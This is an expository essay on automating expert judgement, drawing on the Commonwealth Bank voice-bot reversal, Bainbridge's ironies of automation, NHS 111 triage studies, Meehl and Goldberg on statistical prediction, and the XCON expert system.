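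### Commonwealth Bank: a mistake about how many calls would come

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" on its phone lines. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. According to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*, staff told their union that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

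In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. In a statement reported in iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, it admitted that it had not "adequately" considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The Finance Sector Union said managers had failed to allow for an increase in calls that would last several months.

The union called the bank's claim about falling calls a lie, but both accounts could be true. If, hypothetically, weekly calls rose from 50,000 to 53,000 and the bot handled 2,000 of them, staff would still have 1,000 more calls than before. A manager who looked only at the bot's results would cut jobs while the staff's workload was growing.

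On this evidence, the bank's mistake was mainly a bad forecast. In their explanations, neither side identified a kind of call that the bot got wrong or any knowledge that its designers had left out. Missing knowledge can still add to call volume, however, because a customer whose unusual problem the bot mishandles may ring again, as British Gas customers did when nobody answered their messages. The bank could test for this by counting how many people rang back after speaking to the bot.

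The bank's one advantage over British Gas in the 1990s was that it changed its mind within weeks. The affected staff could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave. Some had worked there for decades, the union said in Belanger (2025), *Bank forced to rehire workers after lying about chatbot productivity, union says*. Most of the knowledge they had and the bot lacked was probably still available to the bank. The failure also came to light quickly because the people answering the phones could see that the forecast was wrong and had a union to raise the problem.

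### Bainbridge: the hardest work and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with leaving people only the work that machines can't do. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where software controlled a process and an operator took over if something went wrong. Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks.

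The operator also loses the practice that would prepare him for those tasks. Bainbridge argued that physical skills fade without use and that people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. People learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. Yet an operator who has to take over probably faces an abnormal situation and needs more skill than usual.

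Bainbridge thought written procedures don't solve this because they can't cover every possibility. Employers expect the operator to notice the gaps and fill them. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

Part of this argument applies to call centres. In the refund office from the worked example, 50 of every 1,000 requests were exceptions. If a chatbot handled two-thirds of the requests, all routine, the staff would have about 333 left, and exceptions would rise from 5% to 15% of their work. Agents with the same time target per case would find the job much harder.

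Agents who take escalated cases all day get plenty of practice at difficult ones. Bainbridge wrote that operators who deal with frequent alarms gain a lot of experience through normal work, and that the most reliable systems may need the most training because people so rarely have to step in. Her argument about fading skills is therefore weak for experienced agents on a busy escalation line. It would apply better to agents whose chatbot passed on one case a week.

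New agents are more of a concern. At the company Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, agents without the assistant took eight to ten months to go from solving about 1.8 problems an hour to 2.5, and half of all chats were on two common topics. If software handled most of those chats, recruits would have to learn on the difficult ones that were left. Bainbridge reported a similar worry about automated plants, which were relying on former manual operators whose skills the next generation couldn't be expected to have. Klarna's new agents may at least know the product already, because they are customers. But they work part-time from home, so they have fewer chances to copy experienced colleagues the way agents at the London centre did.

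Taking over a conversation halfway through is also difficult. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An agent who receives an escalated chat has to find out what the customer wants and what the software has already said while the customer waits, and a transcript helps if the agent has time to read it.

Bainbridge also thought that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking for themselves. The outages are evidence against this, at least for speed, because the agents who had followed the most suggestions improved the most. The slight fall in quality among the best agents fits her view better. We can't infer much about escalation lines from either result, because these agents still handled whole conversations and saw how customers responded, the feedback Bainbridge considered necessary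 for learning.

A proper test would give the same difficult cases to agents who take only escalations and agents who take every kind of call, a year or two after the software arrived, and check their answers. It would need to report recruits' results separately from those of people who had done the job before the software.

Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator if managers dismissed that idea. A call centre could do much the same by sending new agents some of the routine chats that its software could answer. It would lose some of the savings from automation, and some customers would wait longer for a simple answer.

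## NHS telephone triage: from nurses to scripted call handlers

Telephone triage is deciding by phone how urgently a patient needs care and which service should provide it. England's National Health Service (NHS) scripted this work in stages. From 1998, experienced nurses took the calls with the help of software. From 2010, a new line gave most of the questioning to call handlers without clinical training, and since 2017 patients have been able to answer a version of the same questions online, without a call handler. Missing an exception in a marketing script usually loses a sale, but missing one in a triage script could leave someone with a heart attack at home. The NHS therefore used a cautious script and kept clinicians to back it up.

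### Nurses with software at NHS Direct

NHS Direct, a 24-hour advice line, began at three pilot sites in 1998 and became a national service by 2000, with about 1,000 nurses in England. A health minister said the nurses could come from any specialty but needed three to five years' experience after qualifying (Hansard, 2002).

The sites at first used three different programs. In 2001, NHS Direct replaced them with the Clinical Assessment System (CAS). According to Pooler (2007), it held over 200 sets of questions, each for a particular symptom in patients of a particular age and sex. If a parent called about a child's high temperature, for example, the nurse opened the questions on fever, entered the parent's answers and considered the software's recommendation. This might be care at home, a visit to a general practitioner (GP), a trip to the emergency department or an ambulance.

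Managers wanted callers to get the same advice whichever nurse answered, but *Knowledge, technology and nursing* (Hanlon, Strangleman and colleagues, 2005) describes nurses as putting practice and experience first and treating the software as a tool. *Telephone triage, expert systems and clinical expertise* (Greatbatch, Hanlon and colleagues, 2005) found that nurses used the software, CAS, in different ways and gave callers an individual service. The researchers expected standardisation to have only limited success, partly because of nurses' professional ideology and partly because rule-based systems capture only some of what experts do. The same six researchers wrote both papers, so the two are not independent evidence.

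If nurses departed from the software mainly out of professional pride, the NHS could replace them with staff who followed it more closely and lose little. But if they did so because the rules missed things, their replacements would need some other way to catch those omissions.

Interviews with nurses suggest that the rules missed things. O'Cathain, Sampson and colleagues interviewed 24 nurses at 12 sites in 2000, shortly before CAS arrived (*Nurses' views of using computerized decision support software in NHS Direct*, 2004). The nurses reported that the software didn't cover some problems and sometimes couldn't take account of a patient's medical history or how long a problem had lasted. They also had to question callers further to get the facts it needed. For example, a caller might report chest pain, which the software treated as an alarm, and then mention having just eaten a banana and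 lain down.

Yet only one of the 24 nurses felt confident working without the software. A nurse who had spent her career on one kind of ward couldn't know every illness, so when a call fell outside her experience, she relied more on the software, whose written questions added to what she knew.

### Overrides that left no trace

A nurse who disagreed with the software could override it by raising or lowering the call's urgency. Managers at some sites banned nurses from lowering it. The ban protected patients when a nurse missed something serious, but it also meant that a nurse who had found out about the banana might still have to recommend emergency care.

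Experienced nurses could get round this because they knew which answers led to which recommendations. They could choose a set of questions, and a route through it, that produced the advice they already thought right. The record then showed the nurse's advice matching the software's recommendation. The software also influenced the nurses. One nurse said everyone used it "as a bible for the first six months", and O'Cathain and colleagues thought nurses came to regard the script they had learned as their own knowledge.

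Anyone who used these records to judge whether the software could work without nurses would therefore have overestimated the software. The council operators who worked around their forms created the same problem for the departments that received the forms.

This evidence doesn't show that the nurses' overrides made patients safer. O'Cathain and colleagues didn't check the advice against what later happened to the patients. Managers also picked most of the candidates for the research interviews, so the sample may have favoured nurses they thought well of.

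### One call to NHS 111

NHS 111 began at four pilot sites and replaced NHS Direct across England in 2013. Its call handlers use NHS Pathways, a set of linked question sequences that assesses symptoms without trying to diagnose the illness. As *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* explains, the handler keeps asking until she reaches a symptom she can't safely rule out. That symptom determines the "disposition", the type of service the caller needs and how soon.

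Suppose a woman rings about a headache (the questions here are invented and simplified). The handler asks whether the pain came on within seconds. A yes would end the questioning and send an ambulance. The woman says no, so the software shows the next question, whether her neck is stiff. "It's always a bit stiff," she says. The handler can rephrase the question or use an on-screen prompt to get more detail, but has to select an answer. Because the handler can't rule out a dangerous kind of stiffness, the call never reaches the questions about milder causes, and the outcome is an urgent assessment.

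A nurse might have asked how long the neck had been stiff and learned that the woman had had arthritis for twenty years. The handler may also hear about the arthritis, but she isn't trained to judge whether it explains the stiffness. Under the rule, she doesn't have to, because she treats a doubtful answer as a yes. This lets someone without medical knowledge use the script safely, but it also gives many people with harmless symptoms an urgent disposition.

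A clinician can join at several points. A handler who is unsure can ask a nurse or paramedic for help, and in some circumstances the clinician takes over the call. In the pilots, handlers could also transfer a caller to a nurse without hanging up, and they sent 28% of triaged calls to a nurse, according to BMJ's *NHS 111 increases ambulance and urgent and emergency care use* (2013). In the later national service, about half of callers go to an urgent care provider, where a clinician typically rings them back and repeats the assessment. In most other countries, by contrast, a clinician assesses the caller from the start, according to *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery*.

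### What handlers did when the script didn't fit

For *Using computer decision support systems in NHS emergency and urgent care* (2013), Pope, Halford and colleagues watched call handlers use the software that NHS 111 later adopted. Between 2008 and 2010, they spent nearly 500 hours at an ambulance control room that answered 999 emergency calls, at a new urgent-care line, and at a GP service for evenings and weekends. They also interviewed 64 people. Handlers in the control room had twelve days' training on the software.

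These handlers also used their discretion, though often for social reasons. One overrode the software to send an ambulance to an anxious elderly woman who had trouble speaking and hearing. The woman had already talked to two services, and the handler didn't want to put her through a third interview. The handler called the override "naughty" and said she hadn't done one recently. She was using the everyday social knowledge that Collins called ubiquitous expertise, which doesn't require a nursing degree.

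At the GP service, some handlers exited the software early when it was about to send a caller to a pharmacist, because the caller wanted a doctor. That undid the saving in doctors' time that managers had hoped for. With managers' approval, handlers also skipped the questions for dying patients, who needed a quick visit whatever their answers and would have to answer the doctor's questions anyway. An organisation could easily write the exception for dying patients into the procedure.

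The developers also tried to build complex and non-standard cases into the software. When this didn't work, managers in the control room brought in nurses or paramedics as clinical supervisors. They also taught handlers some medicine, such as what happens during a stroke. These managers wanted the software to succeed, so their decision to bring back clinicians is good evidence that the script wasn't enough. The urgent-care line copied this arrangement. One of its handlers said that without a supervisor she would always err on the side of caution and might send an unnecessary ambulance.

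Unlike British Gas agents, triage handlers could get an answer from a supervisor while the caller was still on the line. Pope and colleagues studied how the services used the software but did not measure whether callers got the right care.

### Ambulances after the pilots opened

The government expected NHS 111 to take pressure off ambulances and emergency departments. *Evaluation of NHS 111 pilot sites* (Turner, O'Cathain and colleagues, 2012) tested this by comparing the four pilot areas with three similar areas that kept their existing services. It used monthly figures from two years before the launch and one year after, and allowed for seasonal changes. The main results were published in *Impact of the urgent care telephone service NHS 111 pilot sites* (2013).

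In its first year, NHS 111 triaged 277,163 calls. Emergency department attendances, calls to the ambulance service and use of urgent care didn't change overall, and calls to NHS Direct fell by 19.3%. But ambulance incidents, meaning cases where a vehicle reached the scene, rose by 2.9% (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 4.8%), or 24 extra incidents for every 1,000 triaged calls (BMJ).

The researchers thought that a triage system for people without clinical expertise would inevitably err on the side of caution. That explanation is plausible, especially since NHS 111 handlers could send an ambulance without anyone else assessing the call first. But the pilots also introduced a new phone number and a directory of local services, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the script.

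It also provides little evidence that more nurses would have solved the problem. NHS Direct ran three of the pilots and an ambulance service ran the fourth. The share of calls that handlers transferred for clinical advice was a third higher at the NHS Direct sites, yet Turner and colleagues found no clear sign that either arrangement was better for the wider system. With only four sites, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

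The service's caution also cost money. Turner and colleagues estimated that NHS 111 added £307,000 a month to the cost of care across the pilot areas, with a plausible range from a saving of £118,000 to an extra cost of £733,000. They roughly projected that a national service, which would replace NHS Direct and answer out-of-hours GP calls, would save £2.5 million a month, with an even wider range. A 2017 review, *Has the NHS 111 urgent care telephone service been a success*, concluded that the service had replaced a significant amount of one kind of labour with another, but that nobody had established its cost-effectiveness.

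NHS England, which runs the health service, called the pilot results "significantly out of date", Management in Practice reported. NHS England announced an overhaul the same week to give callers more access to clinicians, according to Pulse's *NHS 111 increases demand for urgent care, say researchers*.

The pilots provide much less evidence about safety. Five clinicians reviewed 54 calls and thought that handlers had generally reached the right disposition, but the sample was small and not random.

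### What clinicians changed when they rang back

*Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on safety. The researchers followed 98,946 calls from 2019 and 2020 that NHS 111 handlers had passed to three urgent care providers in north-west England. Each caller had one urgency rating from a handler using NHS Pathways and another from a clinician, usually a nurse, using different software. The researchers linked these ratings to hospital records for the next 24 hours. Their earlier work on these services found that clinicians lowered the urgency of 74% of calls and raised it for about 12%.

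| | Handlers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Patients rated as needing care within two hours | 70,428 | 19,984 |
| Share of those who went to an emergency department | 20.8% | 46.0% |
| Share of those whom a hospital admitted | 9.2% | 18.0% |
| Share of all admitted patients rated as needing care within six hours | 94.1% | 81.5% |

The handlers missed fewer of the patients who were later admitted to hospital, so the cautious script was safer in that sense. But at the two-hour level, they gave 50,444 more urgent ratings than clinicians did, and these identified 2,911 more patients who were later admitted, or one for about every 17 extra ratings. Well over half of all admitted patients went home within a day.

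The comparison probably overstates the clinicians' accuracy. Patients acted on the clinician's advice, and someone whom a nurse tells to go to hospital is more likely to go, which makes the advice look correct. The emergency departments' urgency ratings are a fairer check, although they exist only for patients who attended. Among patients whom hospital staff considered standard or non-urgent, clinicians had given 24.6% a low urgency rating, and handlers 7.6%. But of the 3,003 patients whom hospital staff put in the two most urgent groups, handlers had rated 52.5% as needing care within an hour, and clinicians only 23.2%.

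Sexton and colleagues concluded that the handlers' triage "cannot be recommended" as a stand-alone service, mainly because it would create avoidable work for ambulances, emergency departments and urgent care. The handlers' low threshold is workable because clinicians ring back and lower most of the ratings.

Clinicians also made mistakes that a script might have prevented. They rated about 1.5% of all callers as able to wait more than six hours who were then admitted to hospital within a day. Some of these patients may have got worse after the call, but the odds of a clinician giving such a rating varied about sixteenfold across the middle 95% of clinicians, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The odds were also higher for calls of under five minutes, in which clinicians may have left some of the software's questions unanswered. Clinicians could depart from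 the script, which let them downgrade many calls that had been rated too urgent but also let them skip important questions when they were in a hurry.

### Callers whom no clinician reviews

Review by a clinician protects only the callers whom the script refers to one. NHS 111 tells about 15% of callers to look after themselves. Sexton and colleagues cite an analysis by Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), which found that 11% of callers given this advice went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Hospital staff judged that most of these patients had urgent needs. Of those who went, 37% were admitted, which is roughly 4% of everyone given the advice. Some illnesses will have worsened unpredictably, but even a cautious script evidently misses some people who need care.

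During the Covid-19 pandemic, when the usual safeguards were weaker, NHS 111 routed callers with Covid symptoms to a separate Covid-19 Response Service with its own script. *NHS 111's response to callers with Covid-19-related symptoms during the pandemic* (2022), by England's healthcare safety investigators, HSIB, examined four patients who died after NHS 111 advised them to stay at home. According to the findings published by HSSIB, its successor, the script did not let handlers assess a caller's other illnesses. A handler could therefore follow the script perfectly and miss a chronic illness that an experienced nurse would normally want to know about.

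The investigation doesn't establish that the missing question caused the deaths. NHS 111 was answering only about half its calls in March 2020, and national messages told people with suspected Covid to stay at home, which may have discouraged them from seeking help elsewhere. An investigation of deaths, with evidence from the families, revealed the gap, which an audit of whether handlers had followed the script would have missed.

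NHS 111 online, which began in 2017, removes the handler as well. *Emergency department staff views of NHS 111 First* describes it as a version of the same software that patients complete themselves. It can offer a call back from a health professional, but nobody rephrases a confusing question or notices that the patient is struggling for breath. In April 2024, people completed 661,987 sessions, according to *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*. About 21% ended with advice to get an ambulance or emergency treatment, and 8% with advice on self-care. In Sexton and colleagues' account, about 24% of phone callers went straight to emergency care. The similar shares may mean that the online version is about as cautious as the phone service, but the two groups of patients differ, and the online service doesn't take children under five.

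The online service is now a large part of the system. In February 2026, patients completed 612,832 online assessments, while handlers triaged 2.05 million calls to 111 and 999, according to NHS England's *NHS Pathways monthly triage data* (2026). The typical handler took just under five and a half minutes from the start of triage to the end of the advice.

The next stage is "My NHS GP", an AI tool in the NHS App that asks patients tailored questions and directs them to a service. In 2026, NHS England said it would speed up the tool's introduction, following a local pilot in which demand on GPs fell. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* reports that the tool will reach more than 200,000 patients over the next year and all users of the app by April 2028. The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* reports that health leaders have warned there is little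 evidence that the wider technology programme raises productivity.

Lower demand on GPs is a poor measure of safety. Demand would fall whether the tool correctly sent people with minor problems to a pharmacist or turned away people who needed a doctor. To tell these apart, the NHS would have to follow the patients the tool sends elsewhere and count how many soon need urgent care.

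## Clinical prediction: when a simple rule beats the expert

Nurses at NHS Direct sometimes overrode their software, but nobody compared their advice with what later happened to the patients. Researchers have made such comparisons since the 1920s for other judgements, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or which illness a patient has. In most of these studies, a simple formula did at least as well as the experts. This is the strongest evidence that codifying judgement can improve it.

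### Meehl's comparison

The American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The studies compared two ways of using the same information about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the information and reaches a judgement that she can't fully explain. In statistical prediction, the answer comes from a fixed rule based on past cases, which a clerk could apply. The rule was at least as accurate as the expert in almost every study.

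*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the oldest comparison Meehl found, which came from Illinois. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners, such as their age, their offence and whether they had ever held a job. He gave each man one point for each favourable fact. One of the 68 men with 16 or more points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

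Burgess then compared his scores with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. For men expected to keep to their parole, predictions from his scores were right 86% of the time, and the psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time. For men expected to break parole, the figures were 51% for the scores and 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while Burgess classified every man. His scores were about as accurate as the better psychiatrist on each question, and adding up points is much cheaper than employing a psychiatrist.

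*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas and other mechanical rules were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties. A later review of 48 predictions, which Recht summarises, favoured statistical rules in 52% of cases and clinicians in 10%.

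### Replacing an expert with a copy of her judgement

Meehl's statistical rules required records of how past cases had turned out, which many organisations don't have. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested a method that doesn't need them. Psychologists call it bootstrapping: they fit a linear formula to an expert's own past judgements and then use the formula instead of the expert. It is an early way of learning a rule from an expert's decisions. The formula is

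predicted judgement = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

Each *x* is a recorded fact, such as a test score, and each *b* is its weight. Linear regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights that bring the formula's answers closest to the expert's. It doesn't use the true outcomes, so the formula keeps any mistaken weights the expert uses.

A rule copied from an expert can still be more accurate than the expert because people are inconsistent. Suppose a psychologist uses two test scores, A and B, to estimate how many weeks of treatment each of four patients needs. On average she allows two weeks for each point on A and one week for each point on B, but her estimates vary with tiredness and mood. Linear regression on her four estimates gives exactly 2A + B.

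| Patient | A | B | Her estimate | Formula | Weeks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 9 | 9 |

Her errors add up to six weeks and the formula's to two. The formula keeps her average weights and drops the variation around them.

The same method would also drop real knowledge. Perhaps she gave patient 4 eleven weeks because she knew that two high scores together are worse than their sum suggests. If the patients had needed 5, 3, 5 and 11 weeks, her estimates would have been exactly right and the formula would have been off by two weeks for each patient. Without outcomes, nobody could tell whether the formula had dropped her errors or her knowledge.

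### Goldberg's 29 psychologists

Goldberg had both judgements and outcomes for 861 psychiatric patients. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, and Meehl had collected the patients' results on a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used 11 scores from the questionnaire to rate how likely each patient was to be psychotic. Meehl chose this task because psychologists believed that the pattern of scores mattered, which should have put a formula that just adds them up at a disadvantage.

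Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation between predictions and the actual diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical psychologist scored 0.28, and the typical formula copied from a psychologist scored 0.31. The copy was more accurate than the original for 25 of the 29 psychologists. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% of the copies were still more accurate than the psychologists they were copied from.

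An equation that psychologists use to analyse judgement explains the small gain:

expert's accuracy = *GR*ₑ*R*ₛ + *C*√(1 − *R*ₑ²)√(1 − *R*ₛ²)

copy's accuracy = *GR*ₑ

Here *R*ₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome, and *R*ₛ is how well a linear formula predicts the expert's judgements. *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. *C* measures useful knowledge that neither formula captures, such as an informative combination of scores.

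For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ was 0.46, *R*ₛ was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. The copy's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Multiplying by 0.77 lowers the psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07, and the second term adds back about 0.05. The psychologists did know something that the formulas left out, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy slightly more than that knowledge raised it.

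Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings also removed much of the inconsistency. The average scored 0.35, and a formula copied from it scored slightly lower, at 0.33. An organisation that can get several opinions on every case may therefore gain nothing from bootstrapping. The best single psychologist scored 0.39, and a simple formula Goldberg had developed from actual diagnoses scored 0.44.

### Do the expert's weights matter?

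In 1974, Dawes and Corrigan tested whether bootstrapping worked because it captured how experts weigh information. They compared copied formulas with formulas whose weights they had picked at random. They chose only the direction of each weight, so that better grades, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every fact equal weight after putting all the facts on a common scale. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives the average correlations with the true outcome:

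| What people predicted | People | Copied formula | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Lecturers' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values experimenters gave to shapes | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

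Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights, and equal weights did better than both. Exact weights often matter little because formulas that use the same facts in the same direction tend to give similar answers. For example, if X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

The experts contributed by choosing the facts. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that success depends on knowing which variables matter and then adding them up. Dawes illustrates this with doctors who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. The doctors recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated how severe the disease was overall. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long patients survived, but a formula based on the features they had recorded did. The formula replaced the doctors' overall ratings, but doctors still had to examine the biopsies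 and record the features.

Dawes knew of only one published case in which experts beat formulas copied from their own judgements. In it, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time, and the formulas 72% of the time. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some very uneven financial ratios, and 72% of the formulas then did better than the officers. Scripting a judgement can evidently fail because of a technical choice unrelated to the expert's knowledge.

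Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 judgement tasks (249 in the version published in 2008). People's average accuracy was 0.55, and the estimated accuracy of formulas derived from their judgements was 0.64. The formulas' advantage was smaller when people had more expertise, could learn from practice, or had to work out the facts themselves instead of receiving them from the researchers. Those conditions are common in skilled work, so the average advantage probably overstates what an organisation would gain by replacing experienced staff. According to *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, earlier reviews didn't properly correct for measurement error, which could distort comparisons between kinds of task.

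### The broken leg

Meehl recognised that an expert may notice something the formula leaves out. In his example, a statistical table gives a 90% chance that a Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Even a well-designed table would not include broken legs, so anyone who knows about his should ignore the table.

Meehl didn't think this justified letting experts depart from a formula whenever they liked. He argued that someone should count how often a clinician is right when she says a case is different. If she is less accurate than the table, her employer should ignore her.

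Suppose a formula makes 1,000 predictions like the one about Glotz and gets 900 right. Ten of the 100 mistakes involve something like a broken leg. An expert who overrides only those ten raises the total to 910. But if she also overrides 40 ordinary cases because something seems unusual, such as a slight limp, she does worse. The formula would have been right in about 36 of them, so she adds about 36 mistakes and corrects about four. Her total falls to about 878, below the formula's 900, even though she caught all ten of the real exceptions.

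### When people could override

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could still hire against the test's recommendation. Among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to overrule the test more often hired workers who left sooner on average. The managers may have known things about applicants that the test missed, but they also overruled it when they were biased or mistaken.

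Overrides did better in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), in which Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies. Software produced each forecast, and planners could adjust it for exceptional circumstances. The adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy, and planners were too optimistic when they raised a forecast. A planner who makes a large change probably has a specific reason, such as a lost customer, and that is much more like the broken-leg case than a feeling that the figure looks low would be.

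People can also overreact to a formula's mistakes. Dawes knew of a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan, that tried Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis and dropped it because it made obvious errors. The staff knew enough to notice the errors, which is a safeguard. But neither Dawes nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who had done better than the formula, so the hospital may have made more errors after dropping it, but ones that were harder to see.

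An exception may also do harm that the person making it doesn't see. Dawes pointed out that when a university admits a student with a low score because of a special talent, it must reject someone with a higher score. The rejected student might have had an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

These results support letting staff override a formula in limited cases. An employer could ask staff to state which fact the formula leaves out, record the formula's recommendation, and check the outcome later. The NHS Direct nurses who chose their answers to get the advice they wanted made such a check impossible.

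### Rare harms and changed conditions

Average accuracy is a poor guide when some mistakes are much worse than others, as in the refund office. In the cinema example, the expert who overrides too often makes 32 extra mistakes on ordinary cases and avoids ten on exceptional ones. Her overrides reduce the total harm if a mistake on an exceptional case does more than 3.2 times as much harm as one on an ordinary case.

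Critics put a version of this objection to Dawes, who replied that most such choices involve ranking candidates and that the critics hadn't specified any losses that would change the result. His reply works well for a university with ten places to fill, but less well for telephone triage, where a formula could rank most callers correctly and still miss the rare heart attack. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that their measure treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, which they may not be in real work.

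Recht argues that scoring by averages makes the formula's success almost inevitable. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 70 of them will reoffend. A rule based only on those records must make the same prediction for everyone, and its best prediction, that they will reoffend, is right 70 times. A clinician with no other information can't expect to do better. Counting past cases is the natural way to find the right prediction for each group. But this can't be the full explanation, because Dawes and Corrigan's random weights didn't come from past outcomes and still did at least as well as the judges.

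Recht's argument also depends on future cases resembling past ones. He notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. An expert might notice sooner that conditions have changed, or might cling to old habits. The comparisons of experts and formulas described here don't settle this, because they didn't track both through such a change.

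Bootstrapping is especially exposed to this problem. Goldberg tested it on patients whose diagnoses he knew, but he recommended it for situations where outcomes are unavailable. Without outcomes, an organisation would have no way to discover that its formula had stopped working.

An organisation that relies on a formula might have fewer people able to notice when the formula needs new facts. Goldberg thought that capturing an expert's judgement in a formula had the advantage of freeing the expert for other work. But the psychologists in his study only rated old cases, and nobody lost a job or years of practice to the formula. Recht warns that people who constantly defer to such rules can lose their expertise, which an organisation would still need to decide which new facts to include in the formula.

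## Expert systems: what was lost between the interview and the rule

Goldberg copied psychologists' judgements into formulas without asking how they reached them. An expert system is a program that applies specialists' knowledge to a narrow task, and in the 1970s and 1980s the builders of these systems usually interviewed the specialists instead. Their results are a historical test of whether a machine can do a job from what experts say about it. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used one such program, XCON, for years. It was useful only because Digital kept a team correcting and extending it.

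### From an interview to a rule

The interviewers were known as knowledge engineers. Roy's *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation* describes them as usually graduate students, who sat with an expert and slowly turned complicated reasoning into simple production rules. A production rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then do this". The program keeps a list of facts about the case, finds a rule whose conditions match them, and carries out that rule's action, which changes the facts. It repeats this until no rule matches.

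XCON, which its developers called R1, worked out how to assemble computers. Digital let customers choose from hundreds of parts, so most of its machines were one of a kind. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams for the technicians who built the machine. Digital had tried and failed several times to automate this work with conventional software.

John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, began work on XCON in December 1978. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) includes one of its rules. Simplified, the rule applies when XCON is fitting circuit boards into a cabinet. If the next board connects terminals to the computer, has no panel space yet, and would fit in the free slots, the program checks for panel space.

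McDermott wrote such rules from manuals and conversations, then ran the program on customers' orders. Digital's experts checked the resulting layouts. When an expert found a mistake, the expert and McDermott worked out when the program's action was wrong and what it should have done instead. McDermott then changed or added rules.

### A rule that the factory couldn't use

Customers often forgot to order a part that another part needed. XCON's way of dealing with this amounts to one rule:

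- IF a part on the order needs a second part,
- AND the second part is not on the order,
- THEN add the second part.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive but not the controller that connects it to the computer. XCON adds the controller and produces a layout that would work. An expert who checks whether the parts fit together will approve it.

In July 1980, a factory manager complained about this. About 20% of orders were incomplete, and for these the factory built as much of the machine as it could and contacted the customer. Some customers wanted the missing part, and others wanted the drive shipped separately as a spare. The factory couldn't use XCON's layout because the program had already added the controller. The complaint shocked McDermott, since adding missing parts was one of the main reasons for building XCON.

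The developers made XCON lay out each incomplete order a second time, without the parts that lacked something. This took about 50 rules and less than a month of one person's work. The program still couldn't tell what the customer wanted, so the factory kept asking.

The factory staff could easily state all of this knowledge, and did so once the layouts got in their way, so none of it was tacit in Polanyi's sense. In Harry Collins's terms, the missing knowledge was relational. The developers had learned from experts how parts fit together, but not what the factory did with an incomplete order.

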